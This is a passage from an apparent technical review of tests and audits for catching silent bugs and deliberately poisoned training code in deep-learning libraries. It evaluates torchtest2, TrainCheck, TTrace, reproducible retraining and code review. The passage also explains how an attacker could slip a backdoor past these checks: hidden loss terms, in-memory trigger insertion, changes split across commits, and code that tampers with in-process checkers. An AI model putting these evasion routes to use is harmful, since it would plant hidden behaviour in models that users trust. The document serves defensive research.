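Gwardys used this method to evaluate torchtest2's 18 checks. The first round inserted 17 kinds of silent fault into 103 working models, one fault at a time, and produced 1,411 faulty models. But Gwardys had also used those 103 models to improve the checks. For a fairer round, Gwardys froze the code, picked 191 models from families not used in its development, and inserted 15 of the 17 kinds of fault, which produced 2,561 faulty models. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty model and passed on the original.

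Four simpler tests ran on the same models. The smoke test required one training step to run and return a finite loss. The overfitting test required the loss on one batch to fall by at least 10% within 100 steps. The checks from torchtest, a library from 2019, required every parameter to change after one step and the outputs to be finite. A training monitor watched 100 steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients or a loss that didn't fall.

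| Test | Inserted faults detected | Unaltered models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2, 18 checks | 78% | 6% |
| Training monitor | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest (2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Smoke test | 0% | 0% |

The smoke test caught no faults, which was almost guaranteed because Gwardys chose faults that don't crash the program. The overfitting test's result is more surprising, since practitioners recommend that test so often. Nearly all of its detections came from three kinds of fault that stop the model from learning: undefined gradients, a learning rate of zero, and a loss disconnected from the gradient code. It caught at most 5% of the faults of any other kind.

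The first round included both faults that alter the loss directly, so its results show more clearly what each test can detect:

| Inserted fault | torchtest2 | Overfitting | Smoke test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss left as a list of numbers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss disconnected from the gradient code | 96% | 89% | 0% |
| Learning rate of zero | 96% | 89% | 0% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer | 96% | 5% | 0% |
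| Layer never used | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention mask ignored | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Items in a batch mixed together | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Last layer's starting weights 30 times too large | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two loss faults are among the easiest to catch because they break training or stop it. None of the inserted faults adds a term to the loss, so the 78% figure doesn't cover hidden loss terms.

The detection rate also depends on which faults Gwardys thought of, so a high rate shows that the checks work on faults somebody anticipated. The paper lists the checks designed to catch each kind of fault. For example, torchtest2 finds most models that ignore their attention mask, because one of its checks changes each input and tests whether the output changes. The four simpler tests have no such check and caught none of these models.

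The last row is less bad than it looks, because Gwardys's library gave a warning, though not a failure, for 76% of the models with oversized starting weights. But warnings are also common on sound models, and 18% of the unaltered models in the second round had at least one. Gwardys suggests comparing reports from before and after a code change, because a new warning is more informative than one that was always there.

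One check also found a real bug in timm, a widely used library of image models. Its GCViT model divides each picture into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole picture. In a batch of two pictures, all of the first picture's windows are stored before the second's, but the code assigned the two summaries in alternating order, so some windows received the summary of the wrong picture. The model's prediction for a picture therefore depended on which other pictures were in the batch. Its scores changed by up to 0.01, when their average size was 0.21. According to Gwardys, nobody could have seen this from the loss or accuracy curves. The fix replaced one function call with another.

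### Faults outside the model

Inserted faults may not resemble the ones people make, so Gwardys also examined two collections of real bugs. One came from Stack Overflow and contained 28 PyTorch problems with code that reproduced them. Thirteen crashed with an error message, and six were questions about how something worked. The other nine were silent bugs, and a test with only a model and one batch could catch at most three of them. The remaining six were in the surrounding code. In one, the program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so they no longer matched.

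The other collection, from the developers of a tool called TrainCheck, had 18 silent training errors, and again simple checks could have caught only three. The rest included data lost in transfers between graphics processors, compiler bugs, and data-loading processes that all used the same random seed.

Torchtest2 flagged all three of the reachable Stack Overflow bugs and both of the TrainCheck errors that Gwardys reproduced. That is 5 of the 27 silent bugs in the two collections, or 19%, compared with 78% of the inserted bugs. The samples are small and neither is random, but the difference is large. It arises because the test examines the model, while most of these bugs were in the training loop, the data code or the framework. Poisoned library code can also be in any of those places.

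### Silent bugs that reached users

Another way to study tests is to look at the bugs they miss. In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) read 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras, the part of TensorFlow that most users work with. They kept 77 bugs that others could reproduce, that the developers had acknowledged and fixed, and that caused no crash, hang or error message.

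| Effect of the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 30% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 21% |
| Wrong message displayed | 15 | 19% |
| Model changed by saving or reloading | 10 | 13% |
| Wrong output shape | 6 | 8% |
| Slow running or excessive memory use | 4 | 5% |
| Wrong model structure | 3 | 4% |

Shape errors account for only six of the 77 silent bugs, which suggests that more shape tests would remove few of those that remain. The table doesn't show that shape tests are useless, because Keras's own tests had presumably caught many other shape errors before release. Wrong calculations are the largest and most harmful group, and 13 of the 23 changed the model's results.

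Some of the bugs had puzzling symptoms. One user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it and got 50%, though the reported loss was still zero. Another set the learning rate to 0 partway through training, and the weights kept changing.

Tambon and colleagues then surveyed 103 TensorFlow users. Of these, 73% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang, and 45% had encountered a wrong calculation. The true share who had encountered one may be higher, because people can't report a bug they never noticed. One respondent said of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway." The sample is also self-selected, since the researchers had emailed more than 4,000 people.

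Silent errors are also common in PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, which developers use to speed up training and inference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, counted 296 high-priority bug reports for PyTorch in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, or 19%, the compiler silently made a model give wrong outputs. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from converging in training.

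They then collected 77 of these compiler bugs that they could reproduce and ran five published testing tools on them. Together the tools found 26, or 34%, and the two best found 12 each. These tools are much stronger than shape tests because they check values. They generate many small models and compare each model's output before and after compilation. Most of their misses happened because no generated test triggered the bug. For example, 13 of the missed bugs involved a single operation that at least one tool had tested, but only with inputs or settings that gave the right answer.

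Tests also missed bugs because they ran a model only once. In one bug from the study, a model steps through a stored list and should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had reused an outdated version of the computation. The first four answers were right, so a test that stopped there would have passed. Li and colleagues used their findings to build a new tool, which found 23 more silent bugs in recent versions. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

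### The wrong average in Transformers

Large batches need a lot of memory, so many users split each batch into smaller ones, add up the gradients and then update the weights once. This is called gradient accumulation. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, for example, replaces one batch of 32 examples with four batches of 8. The result should be the same apart from rounding, but it wasn't for language models in Transformers.

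A language model's loss is an average over tokens, the words or word pieces it has to predict. Suppose one small batch contains a single token with a loss of 4, and the next contains three tokens with a loss of 2 each. The correct average over the four tokens is

(4 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.5.

Transformers instead computed an average for each small batch and then averaged the averages:

(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0.

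The single token made up half of the average instead of a quarter, so its gradient had three times the weight of any other token's. The error disappears when all the small batches have the same number of tokens. When texts differ in length, tokens in the batches with fewer tokens get too much weight.

Hugging Face fixed this in October 2024. According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), someone discovered the problem in 2021, and another person rediscovered it the week before the article. The error therefore survived about three years after its discovery. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) says only that the issue had been in Transformers "for some time". Once the report reached the right people, they had a fix within 24 hours. The new code sums the token losses across all the small batches and divides once by the total number of tokens.

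Users had also reported the error to the project before. The GitHub issue *Sum loss instead of mean loss should be used if gradient accumulation*, in the Transformers repository, describes two texts with 10 and 100 tokens to predict, where each token in the shorter text gets ten times the gradient of each token in the longer one. One reply ruled out changing the loss in every model because this would break existing code. Another pointed out that the CI suite already had tests checking that training gave the same result with and without accumulation. The discussion later stopped, and the system marked the issue as stale.

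Those tests checked the property that was broken, and they passed. The page doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that the Trainer tests use a small regression model. Each of its examples has a single number to predict, so equal-sized batches contain equal numbers of targets, and the average of the batch averages is correct. If so, the assertion was strong enough, and a single batch with texts of different lengths would have exposed the fault.

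Most other simple checks would have passed too, even a strict comparison with a stored loss for one fixed batch, because the code calculated the loss for each small batch correctly and made a mistake only when combining the losses.

The effect on training was real but small. Daniel and Michael fine-tuned a model with an effective batch of 16, split in various ways, and compared the resulting weights with those from unsplit training. The distance grew with the number of splits, from 0.0196 to 0.0286. They estimated that rounding accounted for 0.0068. Training loss in their runs was always higher with more splits, but the fault can also lower the loss. If the single token in the example had a loss of 2 and the other three had losses of 4, the faulty average would still be 3.0, but the correct one would be 3.5.

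A member of the Transformers team reproduced the problem on a language model with 135 million weights (muellerzr, 2024, *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*). The loss curves with and without accumulation were close but not identical before the fix, and agreed to about five decimal places after it. According to the article, the same error occurs when several graphics processors share a batch, because each one has only its own token count. In a forum thread, *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a user of version 4.46.1, which came out after the fix, reported that accumulation made the loss much too large. The loss was no longer inflated in the development version.

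The same mistake had appeared in Keras on a smaller scale. In a bug collected by Tambon and colleagues, Keras averaged the mean losses of a batch of two (10) and a batch of one (9) and reported 9.5 instead of 9.67. The error affected only the reported loss, not the training.

### The flipped sign at OpenAI

An accidental change can also reverse what a model learns. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe such a case in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on training language models with human ratings. They trained GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. For a text y written in response to x, the training maximised

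r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where r is the predicted human rating, π is the probability that the model in training gives the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from natural language, and β sets its strength.

While reorganising the code, somebody accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because it would also reward the model for drifting from the original model. But the same bug flipped the sign of the drift penalty a second time, so the penalty still worked as intended. The training therefore maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), and the model learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

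Suppose an acceptable text has a rating of 2, an explicit one has a rating of −3, and each has a penalty of 0.5. The correct scores are 1.5 and −3.5, and the faulty ones are −2.5 and 2.5. All four are single finite numbers, and a model can learn equally well from either pair, so a shape test, a smoke test and a check that the weights change would all pass. A test asserting that the acceptable text scores higher than the explicit one would fail.

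The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

### From accidents to deliberate changes

In these cases, a popular library had a wrong loss for years while its tests passed, and a reversed training objective went unnoticed for a whole run. Nobody had tried to hide either error. An attacker can do at least as well, and can also try several versions of a change. If each version independently had a 22% chance of passing torchtest2, an attacker who tried ten would have a 92% chance that at least one passed. Real versions wouldn't be independent, and most would also have to work as backdoors, but a detection rate for random faults still overstates the protection against someone who can run the test first.

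Tests can miss attacks for the same reasons they missed the accidents. The compiler bug that appeared on the fifth run resembles a hidden loss term that activates only when training is nearly finished. The gradient-accumulation tests apparently used only data on which the faulty formula gave the right answer, and an attacker who reads a test can deliberately write faulty code that gives the right answer on that test's data.

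The way people eventually found the accidental faults is much less reassuring, because a backdoor would avoid most of the symptoms that exposed them. OLMo's developers saw that training had failed. Anyone who read the GPT-2 model's output could tell that something was wrong, and Keras users noticed bad accuracy or strange messages. Accidental errors often make a model worse, so somebody eventually looks for the cause, but a backdoor gives the model's owner no such reason to look. The counts of silent bugs have the same limitation, since they include only bugs that somebody noticed and reported.

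The accumulation error did little visible damage. People found it because two ways of running the same training gave different losses. That comparison might not expose a hidden loss term either, because both runs would include it.

The percentage of accidental faults that simple checks catch doesn't predict the percentage of poisoned code they catch, or vice versa. An accidental fault can be a single wrong sign or a misplaced average, whereas poisoned code has to train the model on a second task. That takes extra lines and computing time, so someone reading the code or monitoring the machine has more to notice than with most of these accidental faults.

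## Checking training against a trusted reference

A hidden task needs extra computation, which appears in PyTorch's record of the operations used to compute each loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggested comparing this record with a trusted copy. Later tools compare the order of library calls, the values computed inside the model or the weights after each training step. All these checks need a reference that the attacker hasn't altered, and obtaining one can be harder than making the comparison.

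### A signed graph of operations

PyTorch records how it computes the loss in a computational graph. The nodes are operations, such as a convolution or a softmax, and the arrows show which results each operation used. In an ordinary training step, the graph covers one forward pass from the weights to the loss. The altered loss code also runs the model on inputs with the trigger, so its graph has a second copy of every layer's operations, plus the multiplications and the addition that combine the two losses.

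Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence looks for this difference:

1. An expert builds the graph from clean code and checks it.
2. The expert saves the graph, signs it and publishes it with the model's code.
3. In every training step, a checker compares the graph attached to the loss with the signed one, and the two must match exactly.

Checking only some training steps would be risky, because a backdoor can work well even if the attack is active in only a few steps. Counting the loss functions in the computational graph isn't enough either, because an attacker can write out the formula by hand instead of calling the library's loss function.

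The weight of the hidden term doesn't affect this check, because a weight of 0.0001 adds the same operations as a weight of 0.5. The expert needs to know the correct sequence of operations, but not the correct loss for any batch.

The defence assumes that the attacker can alter only the loss code and can't tamper with the signed graph. An attacker who changes the data order or the random number generator leaves the graph unchanged. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that altered loss code could escape detection if it updated the model without changing the graph, but they know of no efficient way to do this that preserves accuracy on the main task.

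At least one attack seems able to pass a check that compares the computational graph with a trusted reference. In fairseq and fast.ai, the loss code could add the trigger to a few of the batch's inputs and change their labels before the only forward pass. The graph would still match because it records operations, not the contents of the images. This is ordinary data poisoning done in memory. It might work less well than the blind attack because it replaces some of the user's correct examples and gives up the self-balancing loss weights. PyTorch also lets any code with access to the model change its weights or stored gradients directly, without an optimiser. The blind attack's rules exclude this, but a real attacker wouldn't have to follow them. Both attacks are inferred from how PyTorch works and haven't been tested.

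The defence is still close to a sketch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype with Graphviz, a program for drawing graphs, and showed how the graphs of a clean and a backdoored ResNet18 differ, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. An expert would have to sign a graph for every architecture and every combination of settings. In a mixture-of-experts model, the graph can also change from batch to batch, depending on the router's choices. The newer tools described below don't use signed graphs. Open-1B, a 2026 project, has the most similar aim. It lets outsiders check every operation in a training run by recomputing the results.

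### Rules learned from good runs

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that uses training runs that worked as its reference. It extracts rules from these runs, called training invariants, and checks whether a new run obeys them. TrainCheck does not require anyone to list faults in advance, unlike an earlier tool, TheDeepChecker, whose developers derived its checks from a catalogue of known faults (*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, 2022).

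The motivating case was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. Most of its layers were split between processors, but each processor held a full copy of some small layers. A bug in the optimiser limited the size of these small layers' gradients on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice.

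TrainCheck supports five kinds of rule:

| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two values stay equal, even as they change | Copies of a layer on different processors have the same weights |
| EventContain | One event always happens during another | An optimiser step changes the weights |
| APISequence | Certain calls all happen, in a fixed order | The code clears old gradients before it computes new ones |
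| APIArg | A function's arguments are always the same, or always different | All processors pass the same settings to a communication function |
| APIOutput | A function's output has certain properties | An input processor returns as many items as it received |

To learn the rules, TrainCheck wraps library functions in logging code and records the calls and the changes to the model and optimiser during a good run. It then lists every rule the record might support and tests each against the whole record. If a rule holds only some of the time, TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures, and drops the rule if it can't find one.

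For BLOOM, the rule that copies agree failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers were split. A method that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule, but TrainCheck kept it with the condition that the layer isn't split. It learned the rule from a run on just two processors. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, the rule failed in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first ran.

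TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced real-world silent errors within one training step of the cause. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught two, and tools that check array shapes caught one. Of the two errors TrainCheck missed, one made training stop too early because the code miscounted the total steps, and the other corrupted a saved copy of the model. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown errors in popular libraries.

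TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on 63 programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six programs, and below 5% when they came from two or three. But six programs can produce about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can mean many alarms. In one real investigation, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the bug. The other 48 were irrelevant, including 26 reports that the model never called ReLU, a function it wasn't supposed to use. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, although one toy model took 1.6 times as long.

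TrainCheck would probably miss a hidden loss term. A rule that an optimiser step must change the weights doesn't check the direction of the change, and a rule that one event must contain another doesn't forbid extra events. If every processor computes the same hidden loss, their copies of the weights still agree. TrainCheck also stores arrays only as hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data. Comparing hashes can show whether two arrays are equal, but not how much they differ or whether a loss is too high.

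Developers can add their own types of rules. A rule that allowed only one forward pass per step would expose the basic attack, but it would also flag legitimate adversarial training.

Getting a known-good run is a bigger difficulty. Gwardys notes that a developer who is still writing a new architecture doesn't have one. To catch poisoned code, the run must also have used a clean copy of the library. A good result doesn't prove that the copy was clean, because a backdoored run also produces a model that does well on its main task. If TrainCheck learned its rules from such a run, it would treat the hidden task as normal.

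### Comparing the numbers inside the model

*TTrace* directly compares a training program's values with those from a reference. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different team from TrainCheck's, designed it for code that splits a large model among many processors, a common source of silent bugs. The reference is a simpler version of the program that runs on one processor, where mistakes are less likely.

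Both programs start with the same weights and receive the same data. TTrace runs each for one training step and records the inputs and outputs of the layers, the gradients and the updated weights. It reassembles the pieces from the different processors into whole arrays, then compares each array B with the matching reference array A:

relative error = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

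Rounding alone makes this error greater than zero, and the error tends to grow as numbers pass through more layers, so one fixed threshold wouldn't suit the whole model. TTrace finds the thresholds by running the reference twice, the second time with inputs changed at random by about as much as rounding would change them. The relative error between the two runs at each layer shows how much difference to expect there from rounding.

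Suppose a layer returns (3, 4) in the reference run and (3.03, 3.96) when the inputs change slightly. The difference has a length of 0.05 and the reference has a length of 5, so rounding explains a relative error of about 0.01. If the split program returns (3.3, 4.4), its relative error is 0.1, ten times as much, and it probably has a bug.

Jiang and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis of the transformer, the architecture of most language models. They find that the expected rounding error in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers before it. The proof assumes freshly initialised weights and numerically stable training. In experiments with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed at about the precision of the number format, while the errors from two real bugs were around 100 times larger.

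TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the team reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used library for training large language models, and its companion library TransformerEngine. It also found three new bugs. NVIDIA, which develops both libraries, confirmed all three and had fixed two by the time of the paper. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss incorrectly, so the comparison can expose at least some faults in the loss code.

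One of the known bugs selected the wrong entries from the table that turns words into numbers. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It can also feed correct inputs to each layer separately, which stops an error from spreading and shows where it began.

With a clean reference, the same comparison could expose a hidden loss term. The altered gradient, α₀g₀ + α₁g₁, differs from the clean gradient g₀ by α₁(g₁ − g₀), so the relative error is

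α₁ ‖g₁ − g₀‖ / ‖g₀‖.

For the gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 2) from the earlier example, a hidden weight of 0.1 gives a relative error of 0.36, far more than rounding could explain. The error would be just as visible on a batch where the altered loss equaled the true loss. A weight of 0.01 gives an error of 0.036, which could be hard to distinguish from rounding in a 16-bit format but not in a 32-bit one.

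TTrace can detect the hidden term only if the term is active during the test, but TTrace normally runs one step with new random weights. A tester would need to load weights from late in training and use real data. If the attack activates only after the last 100 losses have flattened out, the comparison has to cover more than 100 steps.

The reference also has to be clean. TTrace looks for bugs in how a program splits the work, and for that purpose both versions can use the same loss function. But if that function contains a hidden term, both programs compute it, and the relative error stays within the range expected from rounding.

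The same reasoning applies to the other alterations described earlier, and the table shows which checks would expose them. Its entries are deductions, because the evaluations of TrainCheck and TTrace used only accidental bugs.

| Alteration | Signed graph | TrainCheck | TTrace with a clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra term in the loss | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if active during the test |
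| Loss code puts triggers into the existing batch | No | Probably not | Yes, if active during the test |
| Chosen order of examples | No | Only if a rule covers repeated data | No |
| False labels from augmentation code | No | Probably not | No |
| Altered random numbers | No | Probably not | No |
| Extra normalisation layers | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Backdoor added by a compiler | No | No | Not without the trigger |

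TTrace misses the changes to the data because it gives both programs the same batch. A batch of real examples in a suspicious order is still valid, and both programs process it correctly.

### Bit-identical retraining

If the same code, data and settings always produced exactly the same weights, anyone with enough computing power could check a training run by repeating it and comparing the weights. Even a one-bit difference would indicate a problem, so nobody would have to choose a tolerance.

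In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine. A reproducible program, in their sense, also gives that result on different hardware, down to the last bit. The deterministic mode in PyTorch and similar frameworks provides only determinism. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version and random seed and turned on the deterministic algorithms, but training still produced different weights on three types of Nvidia processor.

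One solution is to rewrite the arithmetic. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) is an open-source library from Microsoft Research that gives bit-identical training on different platforms. It rounds every result correctly and keeps the hardware's usual order of addition from affecting sums. On its *RepDL* page, Microsoft describes the library as a research project for academic, non-production use.

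Srivastava and colleagues keep ordinary PyTorch operations but control the rounding. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model and wants an auditor to be able to check the work. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors. Rounding fails to remove them when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one machine may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

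During training, the trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each higher hash is computed from the two below it. The top hash changes if any of the saved weights change. If the two top hashes differ, the trainer and auditor compare hashes down the tree to find the first interval in which their weights differ. For a run with 9,400 saved states, like PyTorch's tutorial with a hash after each step, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge can then recompute only that interval.

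The method exactly reproduced the training of two models, an image network with 23 million weights and GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Storage is the main limitation. Even after compression, the rounding records took about 18 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91 for the image network, or roughly 7 terabytes over the image network's 100 passes through its data. Yet the auditor needed to correct only about 25 roundings per step.

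The scheme works only if at least one auditor is honest. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would remove the need to trust an auditor, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that needed 22 minutes for one step on 16 pictures, where their own method took 6 seconds.

Gensyn, which builds a network for training models on other people's machines, developed RepOps, a library that performs operations in a fixed order on all supported hardware. According to *Verde* (2025), this added about 200% to the time for smaller matrix multiplications and 300% to the training time of DistilBERT, a small language model, on some machines. At the time, RepOps could use only one graphics processor at once.

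Open-1B extends the approach to a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 graphics processors for 29.5 days. They published the data, the training code, a hash for every step and a saved model for every 100 steps. An outsider can replay any step on one ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Nobody could replay the whole run this way, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

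Checking a small random share of the steps offers limited protection. If a dishonest trainer had used secret data in 10 of the 81,000 steps, volunteers checking a random 1% of the steps would have had about a 90% chance of missing all 10.

The reproducible version is much slower than ordinary PyTorch. On the full cluster, PyTorch processed tokens 5.2 times as fast, or 6.7 times as fast when the reproducible version also computed a hash at every step. At PyTorch's measured speed, the 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days. On a single machine with eight processors, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast even without the hashes.

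### Why the second implementation has to be independent

A matching hash proves that two runs performed the same computation, but not that the computation was correct. Suppose the trainer and the auditor install the same library, and its loss code contains a hidden term. They use the same clean data and get the same backdoored weights, bit for bit. Stricter reproducibility doesn't help, because it makes the second run copy the backdoor more exactly. Replaying a run with the same library would therefore expose none of the library code alterations in the table above.

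Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. That is right, because replaying the training with the declared data would give different weights. But the replay uses RepOps and the published training code, as the original run did, so the audit would miss a backdoor introduced by either. The paper also describes RepOps as proprietary. Reproducible builds have a similar limit, since they show that a package matches its source code but not that the source is harmless.

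To expose an altered loss, an auditor needs a second implementation without the alteration. At a minimum, different people should have written its loss code, and the auditor should get that code from a different source. Diverse double-compiling applies the same idea to compilers. How much else must be separate depends on which code the attacker might have altered. A separately written loss that runs on PyTorch would expose a poisoned loss in Transformers, but not a poisoned optimiser in PyTorch that both implementations use.

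Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, show that tools can compare separately written programs even when their structures differ. Their tool diagnoses errors in vLLM and SGLang, two fast programs for running language models, with Transformers as the reference. Transformers may have three layers where vLLM has one combined layer, so EKKA uses language-model agents to find the matching parts and write code that lines up their outputs. It then calculates an error ratio,

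R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

Here X_T is the output of the program under test, X_R is the reference output in the same low-precision format, and Y_R is the reference output in full precision. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The denominator measures the reference's rounding error. If that error is 0.02 and the tested program differs from the full-precision result by 0.03, the ratio is about 1.5, which is probably harmless. A difference of 0.4 gives a ratio of about 20. EKKA looks for the earliest part of the model where the ratio rises and stays high.

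On a benchmark of real errors, EKKA's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30 on average. It also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers confirmed. One known error in vLLM had cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30% without any warning, and developers had spent months looking in the wrong places for the cause.

EKKA checks only inference, so it never runs the loss or gradient code. TTrace compares gradients but relies on matching layer names in the two programs. A tool that could compare gradients without matching layer names would be much better suited to finding poisoned training code than either one.

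Comparing whole training runs is a poor substitute, because the results of independent programs gradually diverge. Donaghy and colleagues also trained Open-1B's architecture in ordinary PyTorch, with the same recipe and data order, and the final losses differed by about 0.2. The runs used different number formats, which may explain the gap. In the earlier worked example, the hidden term changed the loss by only 0.194, which would not have stood out against a gap of that size.

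An auditor can avoid most of this drift by comparing single steps. Both implementations start from the same saved weights and optimiser state, process the same batch, and should produce the same loss, gradient and new weights within a narrow tolerance. Checking 50 steps chosen at random would miss a hidden term only about 0.5% of the time if the term was active throughout the last tenth of the run, but 95% of the time if it was active in one step in a thousand. An attack that rare might fail to plant a backdoor, though.

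Exact arithmetic could remove the tolerance. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), a fast program and a slow, simple one produce the same bits because the specification fixes every integer operation. The results also match on two processor families. If training worked this way, comparing it with an independent implementation could reveal a hidden term of almost any weight. So far the method covers only inference, and both programs come from the same project.

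### Tampering with the checker

TrainCheck and TTrace both run inside the training program. TrainCheck replaces library functions with wrapped versions, while TTrace uses hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a layer finishes running. TTrace keeps the recorded arrays in memory until training ends. A checker that reads the computational graph during training would also run inside the training program.

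Python code can replace functions and edit objects that belong to other parts of the same program, so a poisoned library could remove the wrappers, change the recorded arrays or switch off its hidden task whenever it found a hook. This weakness hardly matters for the tools' intended purpose, because accidental bugs aren't designed to evade checks. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) presents TrainCheck as a way to stop silent failures from wasting computing power and engineers' time, a purpose that doesn't involve an attacker.

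It is safer to save the weights during training and recompute selected steps on another machine with clean software. Poisoned code could still save false weights, but each saved state must follow from the one before, and the last must be the model that the user receives. If that model contains a backdoor from a hidden loss, clean code will fail to reproduce at least one saved state from the one before it, and an auditor who checks them all will find the mismatch.

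The auditor must rebuild the batches from the original data, because the training program's own records could contain triggers and false labels. Open-1B makes this possible because its order of examples depends only on a published seed and the list of data files, not on the number of processors. If the auditor uses independently written code for shuffling, augmentation and random numbers, the same procedure would also expose attacks on those parts of the training step, which comparisons on a shared batch miss.

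## What code review can catch

Code review takes only a person to read a proposed change, and open-source projects already ask someone to do this. It doesn't need the clean software, saved weights and large amount of computing time that recomputing a training run requires. In 2021 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called manual review the only defence then in use against malicious code in open-source machine-learning frameworks. They wrote that backdoors like theirs "can be discovered by code inspection and analysis", and hoped that developers would carefully review what every change adds.

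They are right that reviewers could find the evidence, since a poisoned loss has to exist somewhere as readable source code. But their paper doesn't test whether reviewers would find it, and experiments with other hidden flaws give much less reason for confidence.

### What the reviewer sees and has to infer

A reviewer on a site such as GitHub normally works from a diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds, along with a few unchanged lines around them. The contributor's description and the test results appear next to it. For the blind attack, the added lines would compare the current loss with a threshold, alter a copy of the inputs, produce new labels, run the model a second time and return a weighted sum. The reviewer can see all of these steps but has to infer their purpose.

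A contributor could present these lines as an option that makes models more robust. The second run of the model could pass for adversarial training, and the threshold that delays the extra work until late in training looks like a way to save time. The labels are the clearest difference, because robustness training normally keeps the correct label for an altered picture, while the backdoor assigns the attacker's. But a changed label isn't proof of a backdoor, because some standard methods also change labels. CutMix mixes the labels of two pictures, and label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. The reviewer has to trace where the new labels come from, perhaps into another file, and then decide whether any legitimate method needs them.

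The surrounding code makes the extra term harder to notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that fairseq, transformers and fast.ai each contained several loss computations for specific image and language tasks. Another such computation would look normal, and a reviewer who knows image classification well may not know what a speech recognition loss should contain.

An attacker could also split the backdoor across several changes so that no single diff contains all of it. The first might let users add any extra loss term, the second might add a way to transform inputs, and the third might turn both on by default.

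A reviewer, though, can ask the contributor questions, which a test can't do. If asked why the loss runs the model twice, an honest contributor can usually explain the reason and name the published method behind it. An attacker has to invent an answer, which a specialist may recognize as false.

### Reviewers who are not looking for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change to a Java program and to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. The change had two security flaws: it wrote sensitive data into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

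Of the 33 people who got no further instructions, one found the error-message flaw and seven found the weak password protection. Of another 41 who were told that the researchers were interested in security issues, 19 found the error-message flaw and 25 found the weak password protection. The paper describes reviewers who had a security instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate for the password flaw rose about threefold, from 21% to 61%.

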